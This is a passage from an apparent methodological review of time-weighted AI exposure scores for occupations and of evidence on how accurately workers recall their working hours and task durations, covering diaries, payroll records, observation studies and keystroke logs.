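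They give two replies to the worry that the result depends on how they set up the calculation. One is a second version with a different objective: to make the smallest amount of daily time on any task as large as possible, which spreads time as evenly as the conditions allow. For the clerk, this would give deliveries half the day instead of none of it. Across the real occupations, though, the distribution of exposure scores hardly changes. This is a good reply to the worry about the choice of objective, at least for broad patterns. It does not show whether the score for a particular occupation is right, and both versions use the same ranking and the same kind of margin.

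The other reply is that the conditions leave few solutions to choose from. The researchers searched for the solution furthest from their own in each occupation. The average distance, measured across all tasks together, was 1.5 hours, which is equivalent to moving about one hour of the seven from one task to another. In the worst occupation it was 6 hours, equivalent to moving more than four. The researchers describe the range as small when validating the method and as "non-negligible" when listing its limitations, and the second description seems fairer. A narrow range also shows only that the assumptions determine the answer, since tighter assumptions would narrow the range further even if they were false.

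### What time weights change

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the effect of time by keeping the task labels fixed and changing only the weights. The labels come from an updated version of the 2023 rule, so the starting list resembles the 2023 ranking but doesn't match it exactly. Exposure falls for most occupations when time replaces the usual 2:1 weighting of core and supplemental tasks, because exposed tasks tend to be quick. It tends to rise for the occupations that were already the most exposed.

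| Occupation | Exposed share with 2:1 weights | Exposed share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Web administrators | 77% | 60% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |

Forest workers keep tallies of trees, which AI could help with, but they spend most of the day cutting trees, running machinery and maintaining campsites. Actuaries have many tasks that AI cannot help much with, such as negotiating terms and testifying before public agencies, but these take little of their time compared with analysing statistics and calculating premiums.

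Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations drop off the list, nine of them clerical or customer service jobs, including telemarketers, travel agents and bookkeeping clerks. Their replacements include actuaries, economists, statisticians and computer programmers. The 25 least exposed occupations stay the same.

All eleven clerical occupations that dropped out of the top 25 still have at least 60% of their time exposed, and their leaving the list does not show that clerical workers are safer than people thought. Four of them, including bookkeeping clerks, have higher scores with time weights than without. These four dropped out because other occupations rose further, lifting the score needed for 25th place from 0.73 to 0.87. A programme limited to the top 25 would include all eleven without time weights and exclude them with time weights, while a programme for every occupation above 0.5 would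 include them either way.

According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, several analytical occupations also enter the top 25 with only one or two exposed tasks, because those tasks take so long. But the linear program tends to give all the spare time in a day to the longest task. If that task is exposed, a single estimated duration can make the occupation's score very high. Training and development managers, for instance, rise from 35% to 89%. They may really spend most of their week on work that AI can speed up, but it would be good to check this by timing them.

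Broader findings are less sensitive to the choice of weights. Reading comprehension and writing ranked near the top of the skills associated with high exposure under both weightings, and the same set of skills explained 74% of the variation in scores with the usual weights and 70% with time shares. Time shares are therefore probably unnecessary for finding out whether exposure is concentrated in jobs that involve a lot of writing, but they are needed to estimate how much of an actuary's week is exposed.

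### Time or importance

Whether time is the right weight depends on what the score is for. Time is a strong candidate if the score is meant to show how much of people's work AI could speed up, because employers mostly pay for labour by the hour or the month, and hours have a fixed total. Importance ratings have no fixed total, so dividing each one by their sum produces percentages that aren't shares of any real quantity.

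Economic theory also supports weighting tasks by time. Tamkin and McCrory rely on Hulten's theorem, which states that a small improvement in one part of an economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's share of costs. If a worker earns the same wage for every hour, a task's share of the labour cost equals its share of the worker's time. A tool that makes a task 10% more efficient is then worth about ten times as much if the task takes half the week as if it takes a twentieth, regardless of the task's importance.

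The usual substitutes for time are poor ones, at least if the estimates from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are roughly right. Core tasks take an average of 0.38 hours a day, about 1.5 times the 0.25 hours for supplemental tasks. But time varies so much within each group that knowing whether a task is core explains only 1.3% of the variance. The researchers also compared how different measures rank the tasks within each occupation, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

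| Measure used to rank tasks | Occupations with a statistically significant correlation with estimated time, out of 876 | Average tau in those occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Importance × frequency (core tasks only) | 575 | 0.61 |
| Importance | 504 | 0.47 |
| Frequency | 131 | −0.32 |

Importance is a better guide to these time estimates than frequency. In most occupations, frequency has no clear relationship with estimated time. Where there is one, it is negative on average, so tasks done more often tend to have lower time estimates. Perhaps workers tend to call a task important when it takes up much of their day.

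This is hard to reconcile with Bouquet and Sheffi's view that frequency is the dominant signal. Both groups start from the same O\*NET answers, and their shares differ mainly because they make different assumptions about duration. Neither result settles whether frequency dominates. If every task is assumed to take equally long, the ranking by time must match the ranking by frequency. The linear program weakens that link because it gives little or no time to the shortest tasks, which are often the most frequent. The truth may well lie between the two results, as it does for the clerk.

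Bouquet and Sheffi cite wages as evidence that their weights capture something that importance ratings miss. They measured how far each occupation concentrates on a few tasks, expecting specialists to earn more. Wages were about 6% higher for each standard deviation of concentration when they weighted tasks by their frequency-based shares, but about 4% lower when they used importance ratings. This shows that the two sets of weights are not interchangeable. But, like the correlation of O\*NET's own ratings with wages, it is weak evidence about hours, and the expected link between specialisation and pay is questionable.

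Even when the durations are correct, a task's share of working time may not reflect how much automating it would change the job. Landing takes up a small part of a flight, but a system that could land the plane would change a pilot's job far more than one that saved the same number of minutes on paperwork. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the effects on wages and employment also depend on how much expertise a task needs and on whether the remaining tasks become bottlenecks. Importance ratings don't necessarily capture this better, because workers aren't told to rate tasks by how hard they would be to replace. Researchers studying expertise or bottlenecks would do better to measure them separately than to include them in a weight.

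Time shares also change as people adopt AI. Tamkin and McCrory give the example of a home inspector who writes reports faster but still has to visit each house, so visits become a larger part of the job. When GPT-5.2 ranked tasks by length, it was told to assume that the worker had no generative AI. That is the right baseline for estimating how much time AI could save, but O\*NET's frequency answers come from different years, and the recent ones may describe workers who already use AI.

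### How well the validation supports the estimates

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their rankings against workers' opinions. They recruited 86 people online in five occupations and kept the 52 who passed their checks, 10 or 11 per occupation. The workers compared pairs of tasks from their own occupation, judged which took a typical worker longer on one occasion, and then corrected the resulting ranking. The researchers combined the answers within each occupation and compared them with the ranking implied by the linear program.

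| Occupation | Workers | Tau between the estimates and the combined ranking | Average tau between individual workers and the combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources managers | 10 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Lawyers | 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Software developers | 11 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Customer service representatives | 11 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

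If there are no ties, a tau of 0.50 means the two rankings put 75% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.66 means 83%. Four of the five correlations are statistically significant, and the one for customer service representatives narrowly misses significance. The language model's estimates agree with the combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's ranking does. This is quite a good result for the model, because the comparison slightly favours the workers, who each contributed to the combined ranking.

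This evidence supports only a fairly narrow conclusion. The workers gave opinions, and nobody timed the tasks. They judged only which task was longer, so the estimated durations could be wrong by a factor of ten and still match their ranking perfectly. They also didn't say how they divide their week. All five occupations involve mainly desk work, and they don't include massage therapists, forest workers or actuaries, for whom the new weights make the most difference.

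The researchers say they avoided testing the final time shares directly because workers in the same occupation divide their time differently, and these differences would be hard to tell from errors in the estimates. That is a problem with a sample of ten. If a few hundred workers kept time records, however, the average for an occupation would be fairly precise, and that average is what the method is meant to estimate.

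They also compared their time shares with Claude's estimates for 16,510 tasks, taken from Tamkin and McCrory, and found a rank correlation of 0.55. This is not an independent test, because they chose the 70% cut-off for discarding uncertain comparisons partly because it gave the best match with those estimates. They considered only four cut-offs, so the choice probably didn't raise the correlation by much. The two language models may also have learned from similar descriptions of work and so share the same misconceptions. Both problems could inflate the agreement, yet one set of shares still explains only 24% of the variance in the other, so the choice of method matters a great deal for individual tasks.

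The method also assumes that multiplying a task's average frequency by its average duration gives the average time spent on it. Suppose one secretary writes ten letters a day at six minutes each and another writes two at 30 minutes each. Both spend an hour on letters, but multiplying the average number of letters (six) by the average of the two durations (18 minutes) gives 108 minutes. The method overstates a task's time whenever faster workers do it more often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that the size and even the direction of the error are unclear, because O\*NET does not link how often a worker does a task to how long that worker takes.

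The most important assumption is that the O\*NET frequencies are correct. The researchers say they generally take this for granted, and they checked only whether the numbers for a few occupations seemed sensible. In the data, dental hygienists clean teeth about six times a day and run community clinics about once every thousand days, which is plausible. Airline pilots monitor their instruments 5.3 times a day, which is harder to interpret because monitoring is continuous and can't easily be counted.

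The top of the frequency scale causes a more serious problem. O\*NET's highest answer is at least once an hour, which the method counts as seven times a day. A call-centre worker who takes 80 five-minute calls spends 6 hours and 40 minutes on the phone, but counted as seven calls, that work takes 35 minutes. The linear program could make up the difference only by making each call last almost an hour, which is unlikely for a task near the bottom of the ranking. The tasks most at risk of being undercounted are short and frequent, like answering enquiries, updating records and processing claims. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find that these tasks take little time, which they say is why clerical jobs leave the top 25. Some of that shift may be real, but some may come from the limit of the survey scale.

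## Recalled working hours compared with diaries and payroll records

Researchers have checked workers' reports of their total weekly hours in several ways. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such reports to convert frequency answers into hours, and surveys that ask what share of the week workers spend on administration also depend on them. Total hours should be fairly easy to report, because most people have a contract or a rota. If workers got even these badly wrong, it would be hard to trust their answers about single tasks.

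### Answering from memory and keeping a diary

A typical recall question asks how many hours a week someone works. Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011) point out in *The overestimated workweek revisited* that respondents must decide what counts as work, remember every period of it and add up the time, all within a few seconds. Few people can do that, so many probably make a rough estimate or give the figure in their contract. Some may also overstate their hours to look busy.

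The wording of the question also matters. If somebody works 40 hours in most weeks but takes a day off every fifth week, their usual week is 40 hours but their average week is 38.4, so an answer of "40" overstates the average. Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, suggest that many people give their usual hours in this way. The Current Population Survey (CPS) also asks about last week, starting with how many hours the person took off, then how many extra hours they worked, and only then the total.

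Researchers using a time diary add up the hours from the activities people record. These must total exactly 24 hours a day, so an extra hour of work has to be taken from another activity. Recall questions have no such limit. When researchers have asked people to estimate the time they spend on nearly all their activities, the answers have added up to considerably more than the 168 hours in a week.

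The main American time diary is the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics has run since 2003. Interviewers telephone people whose households have recently finished the Current Population Survey (CPS) and ask about the previous day, so researchers can compare the same person's answers to both surveys. Each person describes only one day, so researchers estimate weekly hours by averaging across different people for each day of the week and adding up the seven averages.

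### How large the average gap is

Robinson and colleagues compared stated working hours with hours recorded in diaries for Americans aged 18 to 64 between 2003 and 2007. People said they worked just over 39 hours a week, while the diaries showed about 36. The researchers put the usual overstatement at 5 to 10%, lower than the 10 to 15% given in *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002).

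Frazis and Stewart, economists at BLS, showed that the main table behind the 2011 result can't be right. Among people who reported working at least 35 hours in the previous week, it gives an average of 43.9 hours for women, 46.7 for men and 43.5 for everybody, but the overall average can't be lower than both the women's and the men's. The comparisons with the CPS had also included people who were no longer employed by the time of their diary, which made diary hours too low. Frazis and Stewart repeated the analysis without them.

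| Recall question | Stated hours | Diary hours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual hours, asked in the diary interview | 41.2 | 37.5 | +3.7 |
| Usual hours, asked in the CPS | 40.4 | 38.4 | +2.0 |
| Hours last week, asked in the CPS | 39.7 | 39.5 | +0.2 |
| Hours last week, using only diaries from the weeks the CPS asks about | 39.7 | 40.7 | −0.9 |

The gaps come from unrounded figures. The estimate that workers overstate their hours by 5 to 10% therefore holds up for questions about usual hours, despite the faulty table, but the overstatement disappears for questions about last week.

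The last two rows of the table differ because the CPS nearly always covers the week containing the 12th of the month, which BLS chose to avoid holidays, while diaries cover nearly the whole calendar. In some Novembers and Decembers, the CPS covers the week of the 5th instead. Frazis and Stewart (2004), in *What can time-use data tell us about hours of work?*, found that people worked about two hours more in these reference weeks than in others. An accurate report about the week of the 12th will therefore look too high compared with diaries from the whole month. Multiplying it by 52 would also overstate a year's work.

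The same question about usual hours produced a larger overstatement in the diary interview than in the CPS. Frazis and Stewart attribute part of the difference to practice. People in their first month of the CPS report 1.1 more hours than people in their eighth, and many of those who kept diaries were answering the question for the first time. In exposure research, surveys about time spent on administration tend to question people once and ask about an average or typical week. They are probably more like the first row of the table than the last, so an overstatement of total hours by up to a tenth would not be surprising.

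Some groups overstate their hours more than others. In the 2004 study, college graduates reported 1.6 to 2.0 hours a week more than their diaries showed, while people without a high school diploma showed no significant gap. Frazis and Stewart (2010), in *Why Do BLS Hours Series Tell Different Stories about Trends in Hours Worked?*, studied a sample of private-sector jobs that excluded most supervisors. In that sample, managers and professionals overstated their weekly hours by 1.5 to 1.9 per job, and workers in other occupations showed no significant gap. The largest errors were for second jobs, where people reported about 14 hours a week, over six more than the diaries recorded.

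If a manager overstates the hours spent on every task by 5%, the time shares and the exposure score stay the same, but the estimate of hours that AI could free is 5% too high. A national total of exposed hours would also give slightly too much weight to managers and professionals.

### Checking answers against employers' records

Payroll records don't depend on the worker's memory, as diaries do, but they do depend on what the employer writes down. In a study by Wesley Mellow and Hal Sider, which Frazis and Stewart summarise, survey staff contacted the employers of people in the CPS. Workers reported 3.9% more hours than their employers did on average, and 11% more among managers and professionals. But employers rarely track the hours of salaried staff, so they probably reported the standard week. A manager with a 40-hour contract who worked 44 hours and said so would have counted as overstating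 by 10%.

The PSID Validation Study had much better records but covered a much narrower group. The PSID (Panel Study of Income Dynamics) is a long-running American household survey. In 1983 its researchers asked similar questions of 418 workers at one large manufacturing company, returned four years later, and compared the answers with the company's detailed payroll. The analysis of hours covered hourly-paid workers, all unionized and most full-time.

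These workers did not exaggerate their hours on average, but individual answers were often wrong. *Measuring time at work* (Jacobs, 1998) cites correlations between answers and records of 0.61 for hours last week and 0.72 for hours over the year. A correlation of 0.61 means that the payroll figures account for only about 38% of the variation in the answers. This is partly because nearly everyone in the sample worked about 40 hours, so even modest errors were large compared with the real differences between people. The lack of bias may not apply to other jobs, since hours are unusually easy to know in a unionised factory with regular shifts.

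Bound, Brown and colleagues (1994) found in *Evidence on the Validity of Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Data* that workers reported annual earnings fairly accurately, but that earnings per hour were less reliable. Dividing earnings by reported hours carries the error in hours into the result. A similar error should affect any estimate that divides the time spent on a task by the length of the working week.

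Such noise largely averages out across an occupation, but it is a problem when scoring individual workers, as Henseke and colleagues do with their British task profiles.

### Why long reported weeks look exaggerated

Noise of this kind also complicates the well-known claim that people who report the longest working weeks overstate them most. *The overestimated workweek?* (Robinson and Bostrom, 1994) argued this from diaries, and the 2011 article found the same pattern in the ATUS and among 1,796 Belgian workers who had kept diaries for seven days. Given the noise, the pattern does not by itself show that people who work long hours exaggerate.

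People who report long hours would tend to overstate them even if workers had no general tendency to exaggerate. Suppose everyone in a firm works exactly 40 hours, but a third misremember and say 35, a third say 40, and a third misremember and say 45. The average answer is right, but everyone who says 45 has overstated their hours and everyone who says 35 has understated them. In a real firm true hours differ, so some of the high answers are correct, but upward errors are still more common among high answers than among low ones. If researchers select people because their first measurement was extreme, a second measurement will tend to be closer to the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

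Frazis and Stewart set the point out algebraically. If reported hours equal true hours plus an error, then

Cov(reported hours, error) = Cov(true hours, error) + Var(error)

The covariance (Cov) is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and the variance of the error (Var) is positive whenever people make different errors. Longer reported hours will therefore go with larger overstatements unless people who truly work long hours understate them by enough to offset that variance. So a chart of the gap against reported hours can't show whether people who actually work long hours exaggerate.

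Jacobs demonstrated this with a 1992 survey that asked 3,059 American workers for their weekly hours and for the times they left home for work and came back. From those times, Jacobs calculated a working week that excluded the commute but included lunch. The two measures had a correlation of 0.77. Jacobs then grouped the same people in two ways.

| How Jacobs grouped the workers | Group | Stated hours | Calculated hours |
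|---|---|---|---|
| By stated hours | 60 or more | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| By stated hours | Under 20 | 13.8 | 18.0 |
| By calculated hours | 60 or more | 58.5 | 69.8 |
| By calculated hours | Under 20 | 20.6 | 14.1 |

People with the longest weeks appear to exaggerate by 2.6 hours when grouped by the hours they stated, but to understate by 11.3 hours when grouped by the calculated figure. Jacobs also added random numbers to the stated hours and compared the result with the originals. People who had stated 60 hours or more then seemed to exaggerate by 4.8 hours, although the two sets of figures differed only by random noise.

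Working hours also vary from week to week, so even when people accurately report an unusually long or short week, a diary from another week will tend to be closer to their usual hours. In the Danish labour force survey, only 6,513 of the 14,568 people who had worked more than 48 hours in the reference week said that they usually worked that long (Hannerz, Larsen and Garde, 2016, *Working Time Arrangements as Potential Risk Factors for Ischemic Heart Disease*). A diary from another week would show most of the others working less, even if they had all reported accurately. American diaries are collected two to five months after the CPS answers, so they cover a different week.

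Regression to the mean does not explain the *average* gap, because purely random errors cancel out across a sample. Robinson and colleagues also argue that random error could not have made the gap grow from 1.3 hours in 1965 to 6.2 in 1985 and then shrink again. This reasonably supports the view that people overstate their hours on average, at least at some times and for some questions, but not the claim that those who work longest exaggerate most.

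Random misremembering affects averages for occupations less than individual answers, since the averages combine many people's answers. Robinson and Gershuny (2012), in *Occupational Differences in Estimates of Time at Work*, found that managers and farm workers reported working over 45 hours a week on average. Random misremembering is unlikely to have produced such a high average, but an error that most managers share could have contributed to theirs.

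### Correcting the answers with diaries

If the errors follow a pattern, researchers may be able to correct for them. Walthery and Gershuny (2019), in *Improving Stylised Working Time Estimates with Time Diary Data*, tried this with two British surveys in which workers recorded their paid work in 15-minute steps for seven days. The surveys covered about 4,400 people in 2000 and 3,000 in 2015. Stated usual hours exceeded recorded hours by 2.5 a week in 2000 (38.3 against 35.8) and by 0.8 in 2015 (36.8 against 36.0).

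People who worked evenings, early mornings or weekends tended to understate their hours. Those with conventional schedules overstated them, especially if they claimed more than 40. Walthery and Gershuny conclude that the gap (stated hours minus recorded hours) is not random, which weakens the case for regression to the mean as the whole explanation. The contrast between schedules supports their conclusion. Their statistical model explains up to 67% of the variation in the gap, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it predicts the gap partly from the recorded length of the working day and the number of days worked. If someone happens to record a long week, the gap shrinks by simple arithmetic.

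They then used the model to correct answers in the UK Labour Force Survey, which has no diaries, by matching its respondents to similar people in the diary surveys. In six of nine comparisons, the corrected averages came within about an hour of the diary averages. For men working full-time in 2015, the gap in hours worked last week fell from about two hours to 20 minutes. Part-time hours were harder to correct. Because the same diaries supplied the corrections and the standard for judging them, the test shows that a correction can be carried from one survey to another, but not that the corrected hours are accurate.

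### The limits of diaries

Diaries are also self-reports, and Robinson and colleagues note that people who can't remember what they did may record what they usually do. Someone who normally does invoices on Tuesday mornings might record invoices for a Tuesday morning they spent on the phone. Such errors would make working days look more regular than they are. Asking only about the previous day reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

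A one-day diary also can't show whether a particular person misreported their week, so it can only be used to test group averages. Seven-day diaries can show this, but they take a lot of effort to complete, and the two Belgian surveys had response rates of about 27% and 37%. The rate for the ATUS was between 55% and 58% in its first years. Non-response can distort the comparison because it is related to hours. People who completed an ATUS diary had earlier reported in the CPS that they worked about an hour a week less in their main job than CPS respondents as a whole. Frazis and Stewart adjusted for this difference. A researcher who simply compared the two surveys' averages would have mistaken it for recall error.

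Short breaks also make working hours harder to measure. ATUS interviewers ask about breaks of 15 minutes or longer, so a few minutes of gossip or online shopping usually counts as work. Studies have used beepers to prompt people at random moments to note what they are doing, and have found notable amounts of non-work during working time. Longer interruptions matter more. Someone who is at work from eight to six but spends two hours a day on errands could reasonably report a 50-hour week or a 40-hour one. In the 2004 study, counting all the time between the start and end of the working day added about three hours a week to the diary figures, roughly as much as the gap the diaries were meant to explain.

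### Total hours and hours by task

National diaries record paid work as a single block, which is their most serious limit for exposure scores. The American survey distinguishes main jobs from other jobs, and the British one also has codes for breaks and commuting, but neither divides a job into its tasks. Robinson and colleagues call work "something of a 'black box'" for this reason.

The clinic receptionist from the first example, working a seven-hour day, would spend 3.5 hours greeting patients, 2.1 on records and 1.4 on letters. A national diary would show only seven hours of work. It would show the same if the receptionist spent 1.4 hours on patients and 3.5 on letters, but the exposure score would be 0.65 rather than 0.35. National diaries can therefore check the length of the working week but not the share of time spent on each task. The diaries kept by British public sector workers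 did record tasks, but they covered only one sector and two days per person.

National diaries break housework down by task, so they give some idea of how well people estimate the time they spend on separate activities. In an American study from 1998 to 2001, the same people estimated their time on nine household tasks and kept a diary. They overstated their time on every task. Men estimated 23 hours a week in total and recorded 10, while women estimated 32 and recorded 17. Counting chores done at the same time as something else narrowed the gap by only two or three hours. Asking people only about the previous day, which their diary also covered, did not make their estimates more accurate.

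By contrast, people underestimate their free time, putting it at less than 20 hours a week when their diaries show at least 35. Because the errors run in different directions, rescaling the answers to fit a 168-hour week would still leave housework with too large a share and leisure with too small a one. Tasks within a job may be easier to judge when meetings and appointments fix their times. But answering e-mail overlaps with other work, as laundry overlaps with cooking, and workers don't clock in to do it. Direct tests also suggest that people recall time on single tasks less accurately than total hours. In *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025) found that students overstated their time on programming assignments by a median of 45%.

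## Reported task times checked against observers, apps and keystrokes

An overstatement of 45%, like that of the programming students, is not unusual for a single task. In *Correctness of self-reported task durations*, Pulido, Barrero and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 studies that compared reported times for 182 tasks with a more trustworthy record. The average report was within 5% of the record for 15% of the tasks, off by 5 to 20% for another 20%, and off by more than 20% for the remaining two-thirds or so. Most of the errors were between −50% and +100%, and overestimates were more common than underestimates.

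People could still generally tell longer tasks from shorter ones, but accurate time shares also require knowing how much longer. Suppose a worker spends equal time on two tasks but reports half the true time for the first and double for the second. The reported shares would be 20% and 80%. If AI could speed up only the second task, the exposure score would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. Exaggerating every task by the same factor leaves the score unchanged, so *differential error*, meaning error that is larger for some tasks or workers than for others, matters most.

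Pulido and colleagues consider individual reports moderately correct at best, but group averages reasonably correct. They suggest using the averages to study how common different tasks are in a production system. Their view of the averages seems a little generous, since the errors they list for the 182 tasks appear to be group averages already.

### Watching people work

A cheaper alternative to timing a worker's whole shift is work sampling, in which an observer notes what the worker is doing at regular or random moments. The fraction of moments spent on a task is an estimate of its time share, *s*. With *n* independent checks at random moments, the 95% margin of error is about

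1.96 × √(s(1 − s) ÷ n)

If 30 of 100 checks find a nurse updating records, the estimate is that this work takes 30% of the nurse's time, give or take nine percentage points. A thousand checks would reduce the margin to about three points. Checks could also miss documentation if nurses put it off until the end of a shift, which is why *How do we use the time?*, a study of psychiatric nurses, favors observing whole shifts.

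*Looking into the Black Box of Employment* (Bittman, 2016) describes a phone app that collects workers' reports on themselves at random moments during paid work. Workers don't have to add up hours from memory, but their answers can still be wrong. In *Do delayed responses introduce bias in ecological momentary assessment?*, people described their physical activity over the previous five minutes. They reported less sitting and more movement than their devices had recorded, and for most kinds of activity the error was about the same whether they answered at once or after a delay.

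Observation works best when staff stay in view and their activities are easy to recognise. *Mapping nurses' activities in surgical hospital wards* cites advice that self-reports can be better for work that is mostly mental. An observer watching an actuary, for example, might see only a person at a screen. Many of the jobs with the highest exposure scores involve mostly mental work, so observation is least informative for the jobs where it would be most useful. Managers are easier to observe because their meetings and phone calls are visible, but shadowing them tests their memory only if researchers also ask them to estimate how they spent their time.

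McElwee, Cresswell and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing time and motion methods to study personnel time*, studied seven stockroom managers at six health facilities in Senegal. Two trained observers followed the managers, normally for two days each, and timed every activity to the nearest minute. The managers also filled in a timesheet at the end of each day.

| Activity | Observed share of the day | Reported share of the day |
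|---|---|---|
| Managing family planning stock | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| Managing other stock | 47.0% | 65.7% |
| Other productive work | 9.5% | 15.1% |
| Waiting for clients | 36.3% | 5.3% |
| Other non-productive time | 3.2% | 4.1% |

The managers left out most of their waiting and reported a working day more than an hour too long. But when McElwee and colleagues looked only at productive time, they found no significant difference between the observed and reported shares, because the managers overstated all three kinds of productive work by broadly similar factors. They reported spending 33 minutes a day on family planning stock when the observed time was 12, 227 minutes on other stock when it was 126, and 53 minutes on other productive work when it was 25.

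This is encouraging for time shares, but seven managers are too few to rule out sizeable errors. For other stock, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +10 percentage points of productive time. The managers also had advantages that most survey respondents lack. They described a day that had just ended, and the observers were still there to remind them, in general terms, to think about everything they had done.

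The missing hours of waiting can also inflate an exposure score. If AI could speed up all stock management, about 76% of the working day would be exposed according to the timesheets, but only 51% according to the observers. A score calculated from productive tasks alone could be nearly right about those tasks and still exaggerate how much of the paid day AI could affect. Faster stock management might just leave the managers waiting longer, because somebody has to be there when a client arrives.

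Self-reports look less reliable in the studies of nurses that McElwee and colleagues summarise. In an Australian study, nine nurses under-reported patient care and over-reported documentation. If AI can help more with documentation than with care, time shares based on their reports would overstate nursing's exposure. But the nurses had little time to fill in the timesheets, and compliance was only 56%, so the reports may not represent their usual shifts. An American study of eight nurses found self-reports more useful for estimating the relative time spent on tasks than for estimating how long a task takes. The researchers observed the nurses for five shifts and collected timesheets for the next five, so some of the differences could have been real changes in the work.

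An observer's record also depends on how the observer classifies activities. Sakai, Yokono and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in the working pattern among wound, ostomy, and continence nurses*, had one observer follow 11 Japanese nurses for a week, using a list of 107 activities. If a nurse changing a dressing also assessed the patient and advised the family, the researchers counted all of it as treatment. A nurse who reported some of it as advice would disagree with the observer without having forgotten anything. Workers often do several tasks at once, so part of what looks like poor memory may be a difference in definitions.

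### Records made by software

Software can record some of the desk work that an observer can't see. Hart and colleagues logged the keystrokes of 33 students on an introductory programming course, who worked on their assignments wherever and whenever they liked. After each assignment, the researchers used a questionnaire to ask how many hours the students had spent on it. This gave the researchers 105 submissions with both a report and a usable log.

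A log shows when somebody typed, but not what they were doing between keystrokes. A ten-minute gap could mean hard thinking or a trip to the kitchen. Earlier researchers ignored gaps above a fixed limit, which they set anywhere from five minutes to an hour. Hart and colleagues instead used a statistical model of how likely a student is to be working during a gap of a given length. The model counts every gap under 45 seconds as work and no gap over two hours. For a gap of *x* minutes between those limits, the probability is

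P(working) = 1 ÷ [1 + 6604 × e^(4.99 × (x − 0.01))]^(1 ÷ 58.32)

| Gap between keystrokes | Probability that the student was working |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100% |
| 1 minute | 79% |
| 5 minutes | 56% |
| 10 minutes | 37% |
| 30 minutes | 7% |
| Over 2 hours | 0% |

For each submission, the researchers used these probabilities to decide at random which gaps counted as work, and added up the time. They repeated this many times and took the median total as the actual duration.

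Students reported more time than the model showed for 78% of submissions. The mean ratio of reported to actual time was 2.2, well above the median of 1.45, because a few reports were extremely high, including one of eight hours for every hour worked. To check whether the model could explain the discrepancy, Hart and colleagues worked out the shortest and longest times that each log could support, counting only gaps of up to 45 seconds for the shortest and every gap of up to two hours for the longest. This range was 6.67 hours wide on average, but 49% of the reports fell outside it, so the choice of model can't explain most of the discrepancy. Some of it could be work that the log missed, such as reading the instructions before typing anything or writing code in another program.

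Employees may recall their time more accurately than these students. Many have regular hours and have done the same task often enough to know how long it usually takes, while the students were learning, could work at any hour and had no standard length to go by. But the students had to recall only one assignment, which should be easier than describing a typical week. Asking people how confident they are probably wouldn't help identify the accurate answers. About 79% of the students believed they could remember how long they had worked, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

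The study also covers only programming, so it can't show whether the students would have misjudged other tasks by more or less.

Physicians in Taipei, by contrast, underestimated their hours. Wang and Lin (2021), in *Assessing Physicians' Recall Bias of Work Hours With a Mobile App*, asked 18 of them about their hours and compared the answers with an app that used the phone's location to record time at the workplace. For the previous week, the physicians recalled an average of 57.3 hours and the app recorded 65.6. They couldn't recall their exact hours for 16% of days in that week and 39% of days in the week before it, and for such days they tended to give their regular hours, which were often shorter than the hours they had actually worked.

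The app probably accounts for part of the gap. Wang and Lin report that it correctly identifies 94.6% of working time and 93.9% of non-working time. If those rates apply to all 168 hours of the week, 65.6 recorded hours correspond to about 62.5 hours of work, because the app wrongly counts more time as work than it misses. Time at the hospital also includes meals and rest. For both reasons, the physicians may have understated their hours by considerably less than eight. Those who worked longer still generally reported longer hours, and the correlations between reported and recorded hours were 0.86 to 0.88.

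People are much worse at reporting how much they use their phones and other digital media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons between reported and logged use from 44 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38, which means reports account for about 14% of the variation in logged use. In 49 comparisons of average reported use with average logged use, three reported averages were within 5% of the log, 23 were too high and 23 were too low.

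The correlation of 0.38 measures whether people who say they use their phones more than others really do. A time share depends on how one person's tasks compare with each other, so the low correlation doesn't mean that people would rank their own tasks badly. Somebody could be far off about both e-mail and meetings and still know which takes longer. As with errors in weekly hours, the figure is more worrying for individual workers' scores than for occupational averages.

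Parry and colleagues' results also bear on O\*NET's decision to ask workers how often they do a task rather than how long they spend on it. The correlation was no better for reports of the amount of use, such as the number of calls, than for reports of its duration, so counting occasions from memory may be no easier than estimating minutes. Nearly all the evidence, however, concerns phones and social media, which people use for moments at a time while doing something else. Work e-mail and chat messages are probably similar, but a weekly report or a client meeting should be easier to remember.

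### Which tasks people misjudge

The clearest evidence of differential error comes from an experiment in *Work pattern causes bias in self-reported activity duration* (Barrero, Katz and colleagues, 2009). Twenty-four people shelved boxes, filed journals and typed articles, spending 40 minutes on each task. Half, chosen at random, did each task in one stretch, while the others did each in four separate periods of 4, 8, 12 and 16 minutes. After the session, all of them estimated how long they had spent on each task.

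Participants overestimated shelving by up to 38% and filing by up to 9%, and underestimated typing by up to 22%. The errors were larger when the researchers had split up the tasks. With the largest errors combined, shelving would seem to take 42% of the time, filing 34% and typing 24%, when each actually took a third. If AI could speed up only the typing, the exposure score would fall from 0.33 to 0.24. Participants who ranked the tasks by these estimates would also have ranked one above another when all three took equally long. People's ability to tell long tasks from short ones is therefore most useful when the difference is large.

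In a study summarised by Ergoweb, an ergonomics website, most of the errors in reported computer and mouse use at work were overestimates. According to the summary, some people may not have known whether sitting in front of a computer counted as using it. That confusion is less likely when the task is typing an article for 40 minutes.

Several features of a task seem to affect the error:

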